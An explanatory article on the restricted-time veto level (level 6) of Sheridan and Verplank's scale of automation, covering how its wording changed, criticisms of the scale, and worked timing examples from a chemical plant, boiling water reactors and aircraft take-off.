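# The restricted-time veto level in Sheridan's scale of automation, and when it differs from full automation

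## The ten-level scale and the place of the veto level

The restricted-time veto level is the sixth of ten levels in a scale of how a person and a computer can divide a task. At level 1 the person does everything, and at level 10 the computer does everything and ignores the person. At level 6 the computer announces an action, waits for a limited time, and then carries it out unless the person stops it. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) introduced the scale in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, as part of a long review of how people remotely operate underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. Thomas Sheridan, a professor of engineering and applied psychology at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published a simplified version in 1992 and another, with two co-authors, in 2000. The scale is now a common reference in human factors, the field that studies how people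 work with machines.

### Supervisory control

Undersea work shows why someone would want something between manual control and full automation. A fixed program can do seabed jobs that are the same every time, but many jobs vary, and in the 1970s nobody could build a robot that would handle an unfamiliar one alone. Divers could, but they were reaching depths where the work seriously endangered their lives. Steering a mechanical arm by hand from the surface was safer but clumsier, with poor pictures from murky water and a lag between command and movement. A workable compromise was to give the computer short, well-defined parts of the job. An operator could guide the arm once through the motions of unscrewing a nut, store the sequence, and then replay it with one button, with a stop button within reach.

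This arrangement is supervisory control, in which a computer runs a process and a person (the supervisor) sets its goals, watches it and steps in when needed. As Sheridan and Hennessy explain in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (1984), the name comes from a comparison with a manager and staff. The manager gives general directions, and the staff turn them into detailed actions and summarize the results for the manager. In supervisory control, the computer does both of the staff's tasks.

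Sheridan and Hennessy give the term a strict sense and a broad one. In the strict sense, the computer closes a control loop by itself. It reads its sensors, acts, then reads them again and corrects, with only a blanket authorisation from the supervisor. In the broad sense, the computer need only turn raw data into a display, or a command into detailed movements, without checking the result. The supervisor may be unable to tell which is happening, because everything they see or do passes through the computer. The veto level fits the strict sense best, because a computer at that level has to detect a condition and start to respond without a new command.

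On the same account, the supervisor repeatedly plans, instructs the computer, monitors it, intervenes, and learns from what happened. A veto is an intervention with a deadline. Sheridan and Hennessy's simplest example of supervisory control is close to a veto. An elevator operator sees a passenger approaching and presses the "door open" button, which reverses the automatic closing. If the operator does nothing, the door shuts. Unlike a supervisor at level 6, who has to act before the computer does, the elevator operator reverses a movement that has already begun.

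In 1984 Sheridan and Hennessy reported the prevailing belief that, in most complex technological processes, a human supervisor was far better than any computer-based optimal controller at handling non-routine circumstances, partly because nobody could fully write down the goals and equations for such cases. That belief was a judgement about the computers of the time. They also observed, in a point less tied to the period, that the supervisor of a complex, partly independent system cannot be aware of everything that happens in it, and may be unable to weigh all the relevant factors even with all the information. So the person is there to handle unusual cases, but may struggle most in those cases to work out what is going on.

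Pilots, air traffic controllers and researchers have argued for years about whether people should stay "in the loop", meaning that the process depends on their decisions. In *Automation as alien*, written for an aviation safety magazine, Sheridan (2014) replied that this is "not a binary choice" and that the real debate is about which level of automation to use.

### The ten levels

The table below paraphrases the version of the scale in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). Only level 6 keeps the paper's exact words, as reprinted in *Automation in Aviation* (Gawron, 2019). The 1978 report worded that level differently.

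| Level | What the computer does | Term |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts alone | |
| 2 | Offers a full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | |
| 4 | Suggests one option | |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | Approval level |
| 6 | "allows the human a restricted time to veto before automatic execution" | Veto level |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Full automation |
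| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked | Full automation |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to | Full automation |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Full automation |

Levels 2 to 6 build on one another. At level 4 the computer suggests a single option, which is the one a person approves at level 5 and can veto at level 6. The computer has therefore already discarded the alternatives by the time the supervisor learns of the action. The supervisor can refuse the action, but refusing it does not supply a better one.

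Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the person hears afterwards. Here, "full automation" covers levels 7 to 10 because nobody can stop the action beforehand at any of them, though many people would reserve the phrase for level 10. A supervisor at level 7 may well be able to undo the action later, but not prevent it. Other researchers have added a level 6.5, at which the computer announces the action and then performs it with no chance to veto. The upper end of the scale has never been quite settled. Sheridan's 2014 article has nine levels, omitting the one at which the computer decides whether to report, but level 6 keeps its number and meaning.

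Two terms from other literatures overlap with the veto level. Management by exception is the aviation term for automation that acts unless the crew objects. Under management by consent, the automation acts only when the crew agrees. A "human on the loop" is a person who watches an automated system and can intervene, whether or not the system gives warning before it acts. Gawron also summarises a five-step scale by Endsley and Kiris (1995), in which the fourth step, "monitored AI", has the system decide and act while the person can only veto. Gawron mentions no time limit for that step.

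A higher level on the scale does not mean a better or worse design. Canellas and Haga (2020) quote Sheridan's 2018 explanation that the levels were never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". Sheridan cited the US road safety agency's categories for automated vehicles as an example of levels that do not suit their context.

### Which part of the task the level describes

A single level of automation may not show which parts of a task a computer has taken over. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore separate four functions, each of which can be automated to a different level. These are acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, gives examples of all four. A ship's sonar acquires information, and a laptop analyses information when it estimates how long its battery will last. Some expert systems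 choose, offering one diagnosis or a short list. A photocopier carries out an action, and does more or less of the work depending on whether the user asks it to sort and staple.

At the veto level, the computer chooses an action and carries it out itself once the time allowed for a veto runs out. A system with a time limit is not at this level unless the computer also acts when the time is up. The collision-avoidance system on airliners, for example, issues an instruction such as "climb" when two aircraft are on course to collide, and the pilots have to begin the manoeuvre within five seconds. Inagaki places this system at level 4 because pilots may disregard an instruction that they are sure is wrong, and because the system has no mechanical means of moving the aircraft. If the pilots do nothing for five seconds, the aircraft does not climb.

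The other two functions still matter to anyone who holds a veto, because they determine what that person knows. Inagaki describes an engine fire during take-off. Even if the sensors detect the fire, the bell may stay silent until the aircraft has climbed to, for example, 400 feet, or until about 25 seconds after it reaches the speed at which the crew must decide whether to take off. The designers had good reason to delay the alarm, but the same kind of filtering would deprive a supervisor with a veto of some of the evidence needed to decide whether to use it.

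### A valve on a leaking pipe

An invented example illustrates the differences between the levels. A pipe carries solvent from a tank to a reactor in a chemical plant. The flow meter at the reactor reads lower than the one at the tank, and the plant computer infers a leak between them. Closing a valve at the tank would stop the leak but spoil the batch in the reactor. That is worth doing if the pipe is leaking, but it is a mistake if the pipe is sound and the low reading comes from a faulty meter.

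At level 4, the screen shows a recommendation to close the valve. The operator has to close it with the plant's ordinary controls. If the operator does nothing, the valve stays open.

At level 5, the approval level, the screen shows the same recommendation with a button to approve it. The computer closes the valve only if the operator presses the button. If the operator does nothing, the valve again stays open, and if the leak is real, solvent keeps running out.

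At level 6, the screen displays a notice that the valve will close in 30 seconds, with a button to prevent this. Those 30 seconds are the veto window. The valve closes unless the operator presses the button within that time.

At level 7 the computer closes the valve as soon as it infers a leak, without consulting the operator, and then reports that it has done so. The operator can reopen the valve, but the batch may already be lost. At level 10 the computer closes the valve and sends no message, so the operator may find out only by noticing that the flow has stopped. The operator's silence makes no difference at either level because the computer does not wait for an answer before acting.

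Levels 5 and 6 differ in what the system does if nobody answers its notice. If the operator has left the room, the closing waits at level 5, the approval level, but goes ahead at level 6, the veto level. There can be good reasons to prefer the veto level. Sheridan suggests that when a person must perform some function within a well-defined time, automation should take control, if only to give the person time to recover. Sheridan then asks whether anyone can define such situations well, and how long the automation should wait.

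### When the two come to the same thing

If the operator does not veto, the valve closes at level 6 just as it does at levels 7 to 10, only 30 seconds later. This suggests that the veto level differs in practice from full automation only to the extent that people stop wrong actions in time.

Suppose that the plant's meters produce 20 false leak alarms in a year. Under full automation, the valve closes wrongly 20 times. If the operators at level 6 block 15 of these closings within the window, it closes wrongly only five times. If they block none, it still closes wrongly 20 times, and level 6 amounts to full automation with a delay. The operators may also block correct closings and let real leaks continue, so level 6 can also do worse than full automation.

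Even if nobody ever uses the button, the veto level puts a named person in a position of apparent authority, which the test does not take into account. Sheridan notes that when events go wrong in a highly automated system, it is often unclear how far the pilots or controllers are responsible, and developers need a policy for allocating authority and responsibility. An operator who had 30 seconds to object is easier to blame than one who had none. Whether the blame is fair depends on whether the operator could really have stopped the valve, which is what the test is meant to establish.

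The test also does not assume that full automation is the worse choice. Inagaki discusses the 1995 crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots responded to a ground-proximity warning at once, but they failed to retract the speed brake, a device for slowing the aircraft, which they had extended earlier to descend. Inagaki argues that automatic retraction could have prevented the crash, and that it is hard to think of a reason to apply the speed brake and maximum thrust together. A countdown before the retraction would have taken time the crew did not have, to guard against a mistaken retraction that would hardly ever occur.

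In the plant, where the valve could close wrongly, the operator needs more than a working stop button. Sheridan considered automation that would spot possible collisions and call on an air traffic controller to deal with them. He asked whether the controller would have time to drop an unrelated task, observe and understand the situation, make a decision, and get a message to the aircraft. The plant operator similarly has to leave other work, read the notice, understand the state of the pipe, conclude that the meter is at fault, and get the stop command to the valve. If any of this takes too long or goes wrong, the valve closes as it would have at level 7.

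## How the level was worded from 1978 to 2000

The definition of level 6 used to include enough time for a veto. In 1978 Sheridan and Verplank described a computer that selects an action and informs the person "in plenty of time to stop it". Sheridan's later versions of the scale, including the 2000 version with Parasuraman and Wickens, mention only "a restricted time to veto". A plant computer that gave its operator two seconds to keep a valve open would fit the later description, but almost certainly not the earlier one.

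### The original table

The scale takes up three pages of Sheridan and Verplank's 188-page report. Kaber and Endsley (1997), in *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation*, explain that the two engineers created the levels by assigning each of a handful of functions (getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it, and telling the person about it) to the person or the computer. The table's title restricts the scale to "a single elemental decisive step", so a level describes one decision, such as whether to close a valve, and not the running of a whole plant.

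Later authors usually reprint a ten-line summary instead of the table. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) reproduced the original table's entry for level 6, which confirms the phrase about plenty of time. They added a clause from level 8 about what the computer reports afterwards, but left the part about stopping the action unchanged. In the original table, arrows between a column of human functions and a column of computer functions showed which steps depended on the other party. The ten-line summary omits the arrows and describes only what the computer does.

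In *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles*, Verplank proposed helping operators cope with the poor undersea pictures by superimposing a "predictor" on sonar or slow-scan video (a series of still pictures) to show where the vehicle was heading. In simulations, the predictor allowed good control in conditions where it was otherwise practically impossible.

Distance would also have reduced the time an operator had to veto. An untethered vehicle usually has to communicate by sound, which travels about 1.5 kilometres a second in seawater. If the vehicle is three kilometres away, its notice takes two seconds to reach the ship, and a command to stop takes another two seconds to get back. A two-second window would close just as the notice appeared on the operator's screen.

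On the other hand, much of the work could wait. A mechanical arm about to unscrew a nut can usually hold still for a minute while the operator thinks, with little lost. Plenty of time was probably easy to promise in that setting, and operators needed it because the pictures were so poor.

In a passage that Johnson and colleagues quote, Sheridan and Verplank predicted that artificial intelligence might replace some human functions in remote operation but would place greater demands on other human functions. Level 6 is a fair example, because the computer takes over choosing and acting, while the person gains the new job of noticing a mistake and objecting to it before a deadline.

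### From plenty of time to a restricted time

The newer wording is much older than the 2000 paper. Inagaki reprints it from Sheridan's 1992 book, *Telerobotics, Automation, and Human Supervisory Control*. The National Research Council's *Flight to the Future* (1997), a study of air traffic control in the United States, credits the same line to a 1987 publication by Sheridan. If the Council copied the line accurately, Sheridan had changed the wording within nine years of the original report.

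Both wordings imply a deadline, since even in 1978 the computer would eventually go ahead if nobody stopped it. The 1978 wording, "plenty of time," also requires the deadline to be generous compared with the time the person needs. "Restricted time" requires only that the person's time be limited, whether to two seconds or a week.

The later wording also omits the 1978 statement that the computer "informs" the person, and says only that it allows time for a veto. Sheridan surely assumed that the person would be told about the action, because nobody can veto something they do not know about. But a designer who followed the later wording literally could show a 30-second countdown in a corner of a screen that the operator rarely opens and claim to have built a level 6 system, though they could less easily claim that the system had informed the operator.

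Stopping and vetoing also differ, though less. The 1978 phrase could mean stopping an action before it starts or halfway through, whereas the later phrase puts the veto before the computer acts. The later phrase is stricter in this respect, because an emergency stop that works only once the valve has begun to close would no longer be enough.

The change affects whether level 6 differs from full automation. Under the 1978 wording, a system with a countdown too short for anyone to use does not qualify as level 6. It is closer to level 7, or to the level 6.5 that other researchers later added. Under the restricted-time wording it does qualify, so an engineer who knows only that a system is at level 6 cannot tell whether people regularly prevent its mistakes or never could.

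The later wording is more practical to apply because an engineer can read the length of a countdown from the software. The 1978 wording depends on whether the countdown is long enough, which varies with who is on duty, what else they are doing and how puzzling the problem is. A 30-second window might be ample on a quiet night but useless during an emergency, so the same machine could move in and out of level 6 without anyone changing it. That is awkward for a classification, although it arguably describes the machine accurately.

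Nobody seems to have given a reason for the change. Inagaki calls the 1992 version simplified, and Johnson and colleagues say that authors usually condense the original table, but neither discusses the removal of the promise of enough time. That promise may have been lost by accident when the list was shortened. In the later list, levels 2 to 9 form a single sentence about what the computer does (it suggests an action, executes it with approval, or allows a veto), and a remark about how much time a person needs would have fitted badly. Sheridan may also have wanted a level for processes that themselves determine how much time is available, such as a developing chemical leak. Both explanations are guesses. The air traffic setting of the 2000 paper cannot explain the change, because the wording was in print 13 years earlier.

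Later authors have obscured the change by attributing other versions of the scale to Sheridan and Verplank (1978). Slides from GSAW (2020), a workshop on ground systems for spacecraft, present a ten-level list as Sheridan and Verplank's own. At its level 6, the person can stop the action "within a given amount of time". PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page in a reference work for petroleum engineers, has a "revised" Sheridan and Verplank scale with eight levels. At level 6 of that scale, the computer acts unless the person disapproves, and the description mentions neither a notice nor any amount of time. Johnson and colleagues print the restricted-time list on one page and the 1978 phrase on the next without noting that they differ.

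| Where the wording appears | Version it is credited to | What level 6 provides |
|---|---|---|
| Johnson and colleagues, diagram | Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | Notice "in plenty of time" |
| National Research Council | Sheridan, 1987 | A restricted time to veto |
| Inagaki | Sheridan, 1992 | A restricted time to veto |
| GSAW | Sheridan and Verplank, 1978 | A given amount of time to stop the action |
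| PetroWiki | Sheridan and Verplank, "revised" | A chance to disapprove, with no time stated |

### Air traffic control and the advice of 2000

By the 1990s, researchers were applying the scale to air traffic control, where time was much scarcer. The National Research Council expected large increases in air traffic and thought the only way to fit more aircraft into congested regions was to let them fly closer together. It ruled out simply hiring more controllers and giving each a smaller area. Controllers still did most of their work manually, with some help from automated handoffs and conflict warnings, but the most ambitious new tools could have replaced some of their planning and decisions. Two aircraft on converging courses cannot stop and wait as a robot arm on the seabed can, so a correct veto may be useless if it arrives late.

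The Council thought the right level depended on the machine. It suggested that most people would be happy with an alarm clock or a washing machine at level 7 or higher, but would want a babysitting robot at level 2 or 1, if they wanted one at all. The right level could also change from moment to moment, as when a pilot selects more or less automation for a particular manoeuvre.

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens proposed a procedure for choosing a level of automation. The designer picks a provisional level for each of their four functions, then considers how it would affect the people working with the system. It might overload them, or leave them unaware of what is happening, too trusting of the computer, or out of practice. These effects on human performance are the primary criteria. The secondary criteria include how reliable the automation is and how serious the consequences of a wrong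 decision or action would be. If the level does badly on any of these criteria, the designer tries another and repeats the evaluation.

Parasuraman and colleagues define the risk of a decision as the cost of an error multiplied by its probability. If wrongly closing the valve on the solvent pipe spoils a $10,000 batch, and one closing in 20 is wrong, the risk is $500 per closing. They regard low-risk decisions as strong candidates for high levels of automation, partly because a person who had to make all of them might have no attention left for anything important. The formula is crude, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing $500 million also comes to $500, and few plant managers would treat the two cases alike.

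For air traffic control, Parasuraman and colleagues accept high levels of automation in choosing an action only where the risk is low. Otherwise, they want the computer to do no more than suggest an option, which is level 4. For example, if bad weather forces an aircraft off its planned route, the computer may suggest ways to keep it clear of other traffic, but should not choose one without the controller. If designers automate a risky decision to a higher level anyway, Parasuraman and colleagues recommend leaving a person some part in carrying out the action, as a last chance to catch an error.

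Under this advice, the veto level has no obvious place in risky air traffic decisions, because it is two levels above the limit. Parasuraman and colleagues also class level 6 and the levels above it as giving the computer autonomy over the decision. They would consider such levels for high-risk decisions if nobody will have to step in when the automation fails. This exception hardly applies to level 6, because a supervisor with a veto has the sole job of stepping in when the automation is wrong.

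Parasuraman and colleagues favour high automation when decisions must be made too quickly for people, even if the stakes are high. Their example is a nuclear reactor that lowers its control rods automatically when it detects certain serious problems. They think it is right to bypass the operators, who could not reliably respond in time to prevent an accident. A short veto window would only cause delay, as with the speed brake near Cali.

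On these criteria, the veto level seems best suited to a fairly narrow range of decisions. They must be slow enough for a person to answer, and their errors minor enough that the computer can go ahead when nobody does. Closing the valve might qualify if the leak is slow and the worst result of a mistake is a spoiled batch, but not if it could burst another pipe.

### Objections to the scale

In another article from 2000, on dividing work between people and machines, Sheridan remarked that "the level descriptions as published have been taken more seriously than were expected". Johnson and colleagues, who quote this, suspect that the title of the 1978 table explains his surprise. The title limited the levels to a single decisive step, but other researchers later applied them to all the activity of large teams of people and machines.

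For level 6, the objection is partly about where a step begins and ends. Closing the solvent valve is one step with one notice. If the computer plans to close the valve, drain the pipe and restart the reactor on a reserve tank, a single veto window at the beginning means the operator must judge the whole plan at once. A separate window for each step gives the operator more control but also more interruptions. The scale doesn't indicate which design to choose, and an engineer could describe either one as level 6.

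Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the levels form a proper order. Their example is a slightly altered version of level 6, whose place on the ten-level scale suggests a semi-autonomous machine. They argue that the machine is fully autonomous if autonomy means being able to do the task without help, since it can perform every part of the work. But it has no autonomy if the word means freedom from outside direction, because it works entirely at the person's initiative and under the person's direction.

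That last description depends on the person being able to give directions that take effect. A level 6 machine can do the whole job however long the veto window is. Someone still controls it if the window is generous, but for practical purposes nobody does if the window is two seconds. Both cases are level 6, so the objection seems sound, at least for this level. A designer who wants to know how much control people have needs to look at the length of the window.

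Johnson and colleagues found a more specific gap in the original table. Level 6 is supposed to give the person time to stop the action, but its list of functions includes none for stopping. Approval is on the list, but treating a veto as a refusal to approve would erase the difference between levels 5 and 6, because a person who does nothing withholds approval without vetoing anything. A veto has to be a separate act, with its own button or command, and the person has to follow events closely enough to know when to use it. They think the gap shows how a scale of neat steps misleads people about work in which the computer proceeds while the person watches and assesses it.

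Johnson and colleagues' remaining complaint is that the levels do not help anyone design a system. A designer who labels a proposal "level 6" still has to build it, try it, build something else and compare the results. They would start instead from what the person and the computer need from each other. For instance, someone who is asked to approve or veto an action needs the computer to give its reasons and how confident it is. The computer might report only that a valve will close in 30 seconds, or it might add that the two flow meters disagree and one is overdue for calibration. The second notice gives the operator a reason to suspect a faulty meter, but the scale does not distinguish between the two notices.

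Shneiderman (2020), a computer scientist who studies how people use computers, objects to the scale's single dimension. A scale that runs from human control to computer autonomy implies that more of one means less of the other. Shneiderman treats human control and automation as separate dimensions and argues that designers should aim for high levels of both.

Shneiderman's account suits the veto level fairly well. Suppose two plants both have computers that detect leaks and close valves by themselves. One gives its operator two seconds to veto and no explanation. The other gives five minutes, the meter readings and a veto button that also holds the valve open afterwards. The amount of automation is about the same, but the second operator has far more control. Shneiderman's account reflects that difference by classifying the plants separately, whereas the ten-level scale puts them at the same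 level.

Shneiderman is less convincing when he writes that the goal of computer autonomy was central to Sheridan and Verplank's levels. They proposed intermediate levels because nobody could yet build a fully autonomous undersea robot. According to Johnson and colleagues, Sheridan and Verplank used the levels to describe the range of designs open to them. They also expected the need for good interaction between people and computers to grow. Shneiderman's complaint is fairer as a criticism of later readers who treated level 10 as the goal.

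David Kaber, an engineer who has worked on levels of automation since the 1990s, is among the scale's more sympathetic readers. Kaber and Endsley saw levels of automation as a remedy for the common engineering habit of automating everything that technology allowed and leaving people with the remaining fragments. Intermediate levels kept the person involved. They also answered one of Johnson and colleagues' objections in advance, with their own ten-level scale that distinguishes four functions (monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it) and assigns each to the person, the computer or both together.

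Kaber and Endsley tested their scale on 30 university students, who had to eliminate coloured boxes on a screen before the boxes reached its centre. The students eliminated more boxes when the computer helped to carry out their choices. They did worse when it also helped to generate strategies than when they made the strategies themselves. Whether the person or the computer selected the option made no significant difference. The division of work therefore affected performance, which is reasonable evidence that levels are more than labels. The study gives little support for level 6, though, because none of the ten arrangements was a timed veto.

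Kaber returned to the dispute in the opening paper of a later journal issue on levels of automation. According to EE World's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles*, Kaber acknowledged several conceptual criticisms, including that designers should not use some of the levels and that the levels do not identify who is responsible for the outcome. Both criticisms apply to a veto that nobody has time to use. It is a poor design choice, and it makes a person look responsible for an action that only the computer could have prevented.

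Kaber responded by revising levels rather than abandoning them. The paper's example was a set of levels for automated cars, in which the third level involves more human interaction than in the car industry's standard definition. Jamieson and Skraaning replied in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* that the framework's ability to predict human performance was itself questionable. A revision of level 6 along Kaber's lines could be modest. Like Sheridan and Verplank's 1978 wording, it would require the computer to inform the supervisor and leave enough time for a veto. The designer would have to work out how many seconds are enough.

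## The time a veto needs and the time it gets

The time a supervisor needs to veto an action depends on the steps involved. At the solvent plant, these start with noticing the countdown and end with the stop command reaching the valve. Let T be the total time these steps take and W the length of the veto window. The veto works only if T is no greater than W.

For the valve, T might be eight seconds: two to notice the alarm, three to compare the meters and suspect the faulty one, one to decide, one and a half to press the button, and half a second for the command to arrive. Designers can easily forget the transmission time because no person takes part in it, and it can be much longer, as it was for the undersea vehicle. The veto window may also close before the countdown reaches zero, if the action passes a point of no return first.

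The time a veto needs, T, varies, so the useful figure is P(T ≤ W), the probability that a veto would take effect before the window, W, closes. The timely veto rate cannot exceed this probability and may well be lower, because an operator with enough time can still judge a wrong action to be right.

Suppose, for illustration, that T follows a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. T is then always positive, and a few responses take much longer than the rest. If the median is 8 seconds and sigma, the standard deviation of the logarithm, is 0.6, about two-thirds of responses take between 4.4 and 14.6 seconds. The chance of finishing within W seconds is Φ(ln(W/8)/0.6), where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below x.

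| Veto window | Chance that a veto takes effect in time |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1% |
| 5 seconds | 22% |
| 10 seconds | 65% |
| 20 seconds | 94% |
| 30 seconds | 99% |

Ten extra seconds raise the share of vetoes caught from 65% to 94%, but because some responses are slow, catching 99.9% would take a window of about 51 seconds. A window set to the average response time in this example, 9.6 seconds, would miss 38% of the vetoes. If a slow communication link added four seconds to every response, a ten-second window would catch only 32%.

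The formula simplifies how real operators behave. A visible countdown may hurry them, which shortens T but probably produces more wrong decisions. Emergencies can lengthen T. Inagaki quotes William Rouse, an early researcher on automated aids for pilots, who observed in 1988 that people are likely to have the least attention to spare for an aid when they most need it. In a crisis, the operator may also have to deal with several other notices first.

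### Time available and time required

Nuclear engineers make a similar comparison, because operators must complete some safety actions before the reactor reaches a dangerous state. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a method for estimating how likely operators are to fail at such actions. It divides a response into detection, understanding, decision-making and action, and adds coordination where several teams work together. The time required is the total time for the response. The time available runs from when the operators receive the cue to when the action would no longer help.

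The method allows for two kinds of failure. The operators may run out of time, with a probability P_t that analysts calculate from the distributions of time required and time available. They may also fail to detect, understand or decide correctly, or make a slip in carrying out the action, even when time is adequate. The probability of that is P_c. The overall probability of failure is

P = 1 − (1 − P_c)(1 − P_t).

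With a ten-second window at the solvent plant, P_t is about 35%. Suppose the operators would also let through 10% of wrong closings no matter how much time they had. They would then miss 42% of wrong closings, so the timely veto rate would be 58%. A 20-second window would raise the rate to about 84%, but no window could raise it above 90%. Past a certain length, a designer would do better to improve the notice than to lengthen the countdown.

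In most nuclear cases, the time available (W) and the time required (T) are both uncertain. A countdown is simpler because W is fixed and only T varies. In one NRC example, about a confined space, T follows a bell curve and W is fixed at 60 seconds.

A programmer can set W to any value, but the process sets an upper limit. Suppose leaking solvent would reach a hot surface 60 seconds after the pipe breaks. If the computer needs 15 seconds to infer the leak and the valve takes 10 seconds to close, the window can last at most 35 seconds. A faster leak detector would therefore give the operator more time to object, even with no change to the control room.

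The NRC's 2007 guidance on fires covers how much spare time to leave for people to act. After a 1975 fire at the Browns Ferry plant damaged the cables of duplicate safety systems, the agency required barriers, distance or other protection between such cables. Some plants later relied on staff to operate equipment by hand instead, without the agency's approval. The guidance sets out what a plant should demonstrate before people can take the place of a fire barrier. A designer who relies on a veto to catch a computer's mistakes has to demonstrate much the same thing.

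Under the guidance, an action is feasible if a crew can demonstrate it within the time available. It is reliable only if different crews could repeat it dependably under varying conditions. A demonstration leaves out complications such as a locked door, a stiff handwheel, smoke, water on the floor, a breathing mask that obscures vision, or one person's reaction to a real fire. The plant therefore has to show that there is extra time for these and for recovering from an initial slip. Tests of a veto probably have another weakness, because the operator expects something to go wrong and may notice the countdown sooner than someone in the sixth hour of an uneventful shift.

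An exercise for the NRC, done during an earlier, abandoned attempt to write a formal rule, suggested that the time available should be twice the demonstrated time. The guidance reports this factor of two but does not require it. That caution seems right, because a fixed multiplier cannot guarantee any particular success rate unless the designer also knows how much response times vary. If a demonstration of the valve veto took the median eight seconds, doubling it would give a 16-second window, long enough for 88% of vetoes. If people varied half as much (a sigma of 0.3), the same window would be long enough for 99%.

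These figures also come from much slower work, for which the guidance treats several hours as comfortable and tens of minutes as short. According to the guidance, a simple pass-or-fail comparison may not be possible for complicated actions in a short time. So the method applies to veto windows of a few seconds better than the margins do.

If the demonstration takes too long, the NRC suggests changing the action, for instance by storing equipment where people will use it or by assigning more staff. If that fails, the plant should rely on physical protection instead. Similarly, the designer of a countdown can shorten T with a clearer notice or lengthen W with earlier detection. If neither is enough, the designer should stop counting the veto as a safeguard.

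The American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024) is a standard for calculating, validating and tracking such time limits. The 1994 edition deliberately specified longer times than operators should need in practice. Tracking matters because a limit that was once adequate may become too short. For example, a plant might move the veto button to another screen, or give the operator a second process to watch, without anyone thinking of it as a change to the time available for a veto.

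### The two-minute timer on a boiling water reactor

Some reactors have had a countdown of this kind for decades. A boiling water reactor makes steam at high pressure inside the vessel that holds the fuel. If a pipe breaks and the high-pressure pumps cannot replace the lost water, the fuel may overheat. The plant also has low-pressure pumps, but they cannot force water into the vessel until the pressure falls. The automatic depressurization system opens relief valves to release the steam, which engineers call a blowdown, so that the low-pressure pumps can refill the vessel.

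According to the BWR Owners' Group's *Evaluation of NUREG-0737 Item II.K.3.18 Modification of Automatic Depressurization System Logic* (1982), a timer at a typical plant starts when the water level in the vessel is low and the pressure in the drywell, the containment space around the vessel, is high. After 120 seconds, the longest setting, the system's valves open if a low-pressure pump is running.

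The two-minute delay gives the operators time to reset the system if the water level is already recovering or the signals are false. The timer also resets automatically if the water level recovers before the delay ends. This is effectively the restricted-time veto level, as long as an alarm tells the operators that the timer has started.

Two minutes is plenty of time to press a button but leaves less room for deciding whether to press it, since an operator may have to watch the water level for a while to see whether it is rising or falling. If the median response time were 60 seconds, with the same spread as in the valve example, 88% of vetoes would take effect within the 120 seconds.

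The Owners' Group was considering whether to automate more. In some accidents the vessel loses water without raising the drywell pressure, so the timer never starts and the operators have to open the valves themselves. They would have at least 30 to 40 minutes to do so, even starting from full power with every high-pressure pump unavailable. One proposal was a second timer that would let low water alone start the ordinary sequence after a longer wait, which preliminary studies set at about eight minutes.

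The Group reasoned that the wait had to be short enough to keep the metal cladding around the fuel from overheating, but long enough for the water level to recover in a different kind of accident, in which the reactor fails to shut down. Eight minutes was a provisional figure, and the Group thought an exact one would need detailed analysis.

Several of the proposals also included an inhibit switch that would let operators block the automatic blowdown when they already knew it would be wrong. For example, if the reactor has failed to shut down, operators may inject boron to stop the nuclear reaction, and after that it is important to prevent a blowdown. An operator who can block the blowdown in advance does not have to respond before the timer runs out. Boiling water reactors still use the system.

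### One or two seconds on the runway

An aircraft accelerating for take-off allows far less time than a reactor. If an engine fails below a speed called V1, the pilot should abandon the take-off. At or above V1, the pilot should continue and then make an emergency landing, because there may not be enough runway left to stop. V1 varies with the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather.

The pilot has to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. Inagaki allows one or two seconds for all of this. BCA (2019), a business aviation magazine, reports that some manufacturers assume a reaction time of as little as one second, which comes before V1. In the magazine's example, stopping late adds 500 feet to the distance, and the aircraft runs off the runway.

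Inagaki used a probability model to work out who should make the decision. In the model, the engine sensor sometimes gives a false alert. The pilot may also hesitate, unsure whether the alert is true, or misread the situation, since a blown tyre or a bird strike can feel much like an engine failure. The harm from a wrong or late decision depends on the circumstances. Inagaki then compared the expected losses once an alert has sounded, weighting the harm from each outcome by its probability.

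The result was that the pilot should have authority well below V1, and the computer should have it very close to V1 if the pilot might hesitate over whether the engine has really failed. At speeds in between, who should have it depends on the situation.

A much simplified example with invented numbers shows why the answer changes with speed. Suppose that 5% of alerts are false and the computer stops the aircraft at every alert. The pilot recognises every false alert but hesitates too long 10% of the time. At low speed, let the loss be 1 for a needless stop and 0.1 for hesitation. The pilot's expected loss is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and the computer's is 0.05 × 1 = 0.05, so the pilot should decide. Close to V1, a needless stop is more dangerous and the loss might be 20, but hesitation could put the aircraft off the end of the runway and the loss might be 100. The pilot's expected loss is now 0.1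 × 100 = 10 and the computer's is 0.05 × 20 = 1, so the computer should decide.

In this example, the pilot always judges engines better than the computer does, but still loses authority near V1 because delay has become so harmful. This conclusion depends on the inputs. With these figures, the computer would lose its advantage near V1 if more than half the alerts were false. A pilot who never hesitated would always be the better choice.

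Adding a veto would not help much here. If the computer announced that it was about to stop the aircraft and then waited a second for an objection, the aircraft could pass V1 during that second, and stopping would no longer be the right decision.

Inagaki also considered whether a better display could leave the pilot in charge throughout. An "Engine failure" message means "stop" before V1 and "continue" after it, so the pilot has to interpret it at a critical moment. A display that shows "Go" or "Abort" removes that step. Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, tested this in an experiment and found the direct message more effective than the usual caution.

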